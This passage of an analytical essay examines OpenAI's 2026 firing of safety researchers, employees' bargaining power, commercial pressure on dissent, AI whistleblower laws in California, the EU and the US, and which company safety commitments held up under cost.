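- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable, so that developers could go on monitoring it. According to the letter, directors and senior executives knew about this work, and he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
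- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She said she had asked the IT department to remove it, but it hadn't done so. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

Korbak and colleagues also denied leaking information to the press about a new kind of model that would be harder to monitor, and pointed out that the resulting article had damaged their own work. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

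OpenAI replied the next day that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). The company described a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics, and didn't link the dismissals to METR or the break-in (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

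OpenAI and the researchers disagree most plainly about whether the rules were clear when the researchers acted. OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing the rules with their dates. Employers often have good reasons not to discuss individual cases, and a company whose models could help hackers needs to control information. But the researchers have given specific accounts that OpenAI could contradict, and so far it has made only general statements. The evidence doesn't show whether OpenAI punished dissent, enforced reasonable rules harshly, or did some of both.

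OpenAI fired two researchers in 2024 for allegedly leaking information, according to Woo and Palazzolo's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. One of the researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner, later said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document he had shared with outside researchers. He also said OpenAI told him that he was being fired, rather than just warned, because of a memo he had written about the company's security. OpenAI has denied that the concerns he raised led to his departure. As with Paul Moore's dismissal from HBOS, outsiders have two incompatible explanations and little independent evidence for choosing between them.

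The 2026 dismissals could discourage other staff even if they were justified. Korbak and colleagues wrote that their former coworkers had become afraid to speak, and Wang warned that anyone who worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". The three have an interest in saying so, and nobody has published a survey of remaining staff. Still, employees who don't know which conversation with an evaluator broke the rules will probably talk to evaluators less. The letter asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Doing so would reduce this fear without requiring the company to admit fault.

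### Researchers who are hard to replace

One day after OpenAI announced the dismissals, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) described researchers with unusual power over their employers. The best are so scarce that companies have offered some of them pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives had to prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep these researchers.

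Brockman cancelled plans to give another $25 million to a political group that supports the AI industry, after some researchers had openly criticised it. Employees also said they had helped persuade OpenAI to stop resisting regulation. The company recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill in California requiring independent audits. An OpenAI spokesperson welcomed the internal debate but said the company's policy ultimately depended on how fast its technology was advancing. Another explanation, from sources close to the companies, is that executives now think some regulation is inevitable and want to shape it.

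These examples concern politics and lobbying, which cost a company much less than abandoning a model. There is a little evidence that the same power affects training. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left OpenAI if it hadn't paused in August.

Employees' bargaining power can work for or against safety. Employees used it in 2023 to defeat a board that was supposed to put safety first, and some used it in 2026 to push for caution. It works when many valuable people want the same thing, so it protects a popular objection better than a lone pessimist's. OpenAI could dismiss three researchers, but hardly the hundreds of its employees who signed the July statement on pacing.

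The leverage researchers have from threatening to resign may also fade. It depends on companies needing human researchers, and AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic. If models come to do most of that work, the threat will matter less just as the models become more dangerous. Researchers who want lasting protection for dissent would do better to negotiate it while they are still hard to replace.

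### How commercial pressure works

Release dates, rivals, employees' shares and the stock market put pressure on dissent in different ways.

Once a company has set a release date, acting on an objection means delaying the release. A request for another month of tests, which would have been part of the planning earlier, now disappoints customers and makes one team responsible for their disappointment. Competition adds to the pressure, because customers may switch to a rival while the tests are running. Managers can also cite what the rival might do, and safety staff can't easily refute them because they can't see the rival's plans.

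Paying employees in shares makes dissent expensive for them, even if their employer never threatens anyone. Suppose an employee will receive shares worth $4 million over the next few years and thinks an awkward objection carries a 5% risk of dismissal. The objection has an expected cost of $200,000 to that employee, while nearly all the benefit goes to other people.

A public listing could either weaken or strengthen dissent. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic took different positions on pausing while both were preparing to sell shares to the public. A company about to list wants to look efficient and fast-growing, and TNW connects OpenAI's reorganisation to that aim. After a listing, investors can punish a delay within minutes, but employees can also sell their shares, which makes it easier for them to leave or speak frankly. Listed companies must also tell investors about serious risks, and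 American law protects their employees from retaliation for reporting suspected fraud against shareholders, so an engineer who thinks a company is hiding a dangerous fault from investors has more legal protection than before the listing.

### What the law protects

Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts. They are poorly suited to AI because a company can take a large risk without breaking any law. California and the European Union now have whistleblower protections specific to AI, and a bill in the US Congress would go further.

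| | Who is protected | What they can report | To whom | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company who can act on it | In force since January 2026 |
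| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, former staff and applicants | Breaches of the EU's AI Act | The company or the authorities, and the public in limited cases | Extends to the AI Act from August 2026 |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, security flaws, or failure to deal with a serious danger from AI | Federal regulators, Congress, or the company | A bill, introduced in May 2025 |

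California also requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and inform directors about the reports at least quarterly. But nobody has to act on the reports, which is also true of the State Department's Dissent Channel.

The California law has two large gaps. It covers staff who work on safety incidents but not an ordinary engineer who notices a danger. It also doesn't protect disclosures to journalists or to private evaluators such as METR. Even if Korbak counted as a protected employee, the law wouldn't clearly have protected his conversations with METR, though OpenAI had brought METR in.

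The EU directive covers more people and makes an employer prove it had a legitimate reason for punishing someone who reported a breach. But most researchers at the leading companies work in the United States and may not be able to rely on it. The federal bill would fill much of this gap and stop companies from using contracts to take the protection away. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

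A law against retaliation usually helps an employee after their career has already been damaged. A court can award back pay years later, by which time the model they objected to will be obsolete. The law may still discourage retaliation, especially when managers know that a judge could read their emails.

### Which safeguards lasted

Some safeguards survived when they became costly, and others survived partly because they cost little.

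| Safeguard | What happened | What dropping it would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment's computing power | OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months | Criticism and resignations |
| Anthropic's promise to stop training | Anthropic withdrew it before it forced a halt | Criticism |
| Anthropic's duty to seek internal feedback | It survived the rewritten framework | Criticism, but keeping it is cheap |
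| OpenAI's Critical threshold | It contributed to delays to Astra | Resignations and political trouble after a public break-in |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | It has formally asked for two delays without resistance | A dispute with two state attorneys general |

OpenAI's threshold and its committee withstood commercial pressure best, because people outside management could impose consequences if the company ignored them. The committee's powers come from an agreement with state officials, and OpenAI risked losing researchers and provoking lawmakers if it ignored its threshold. By contrast, executives alone decided how much computing power Superalignment received, and Anthropic could rewrite its own promise. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could in principle have made that harder, but Anthropic still dropped the promise.

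The threshold also helped because OpenAI had written down in advance what would count as a Critical model. Staff only had to show that Astra might be one, not persuade anyone that such a model would be dangerous. Superalignment's leaders, by contrast, had to argue repeatedly for computing power against teams whose products were earning money.

Five cases are too few to establish a rule, and the two successes haven't faced as hard a test as the other three. OpenAI restarted its large run within weeks, and the length of the delays its committee requested is not public. OpenAI is also rewriting the framework that contains the Critical threshold, which slowed its most important model over the summer. The new version will show whether the company keeps that threshold.
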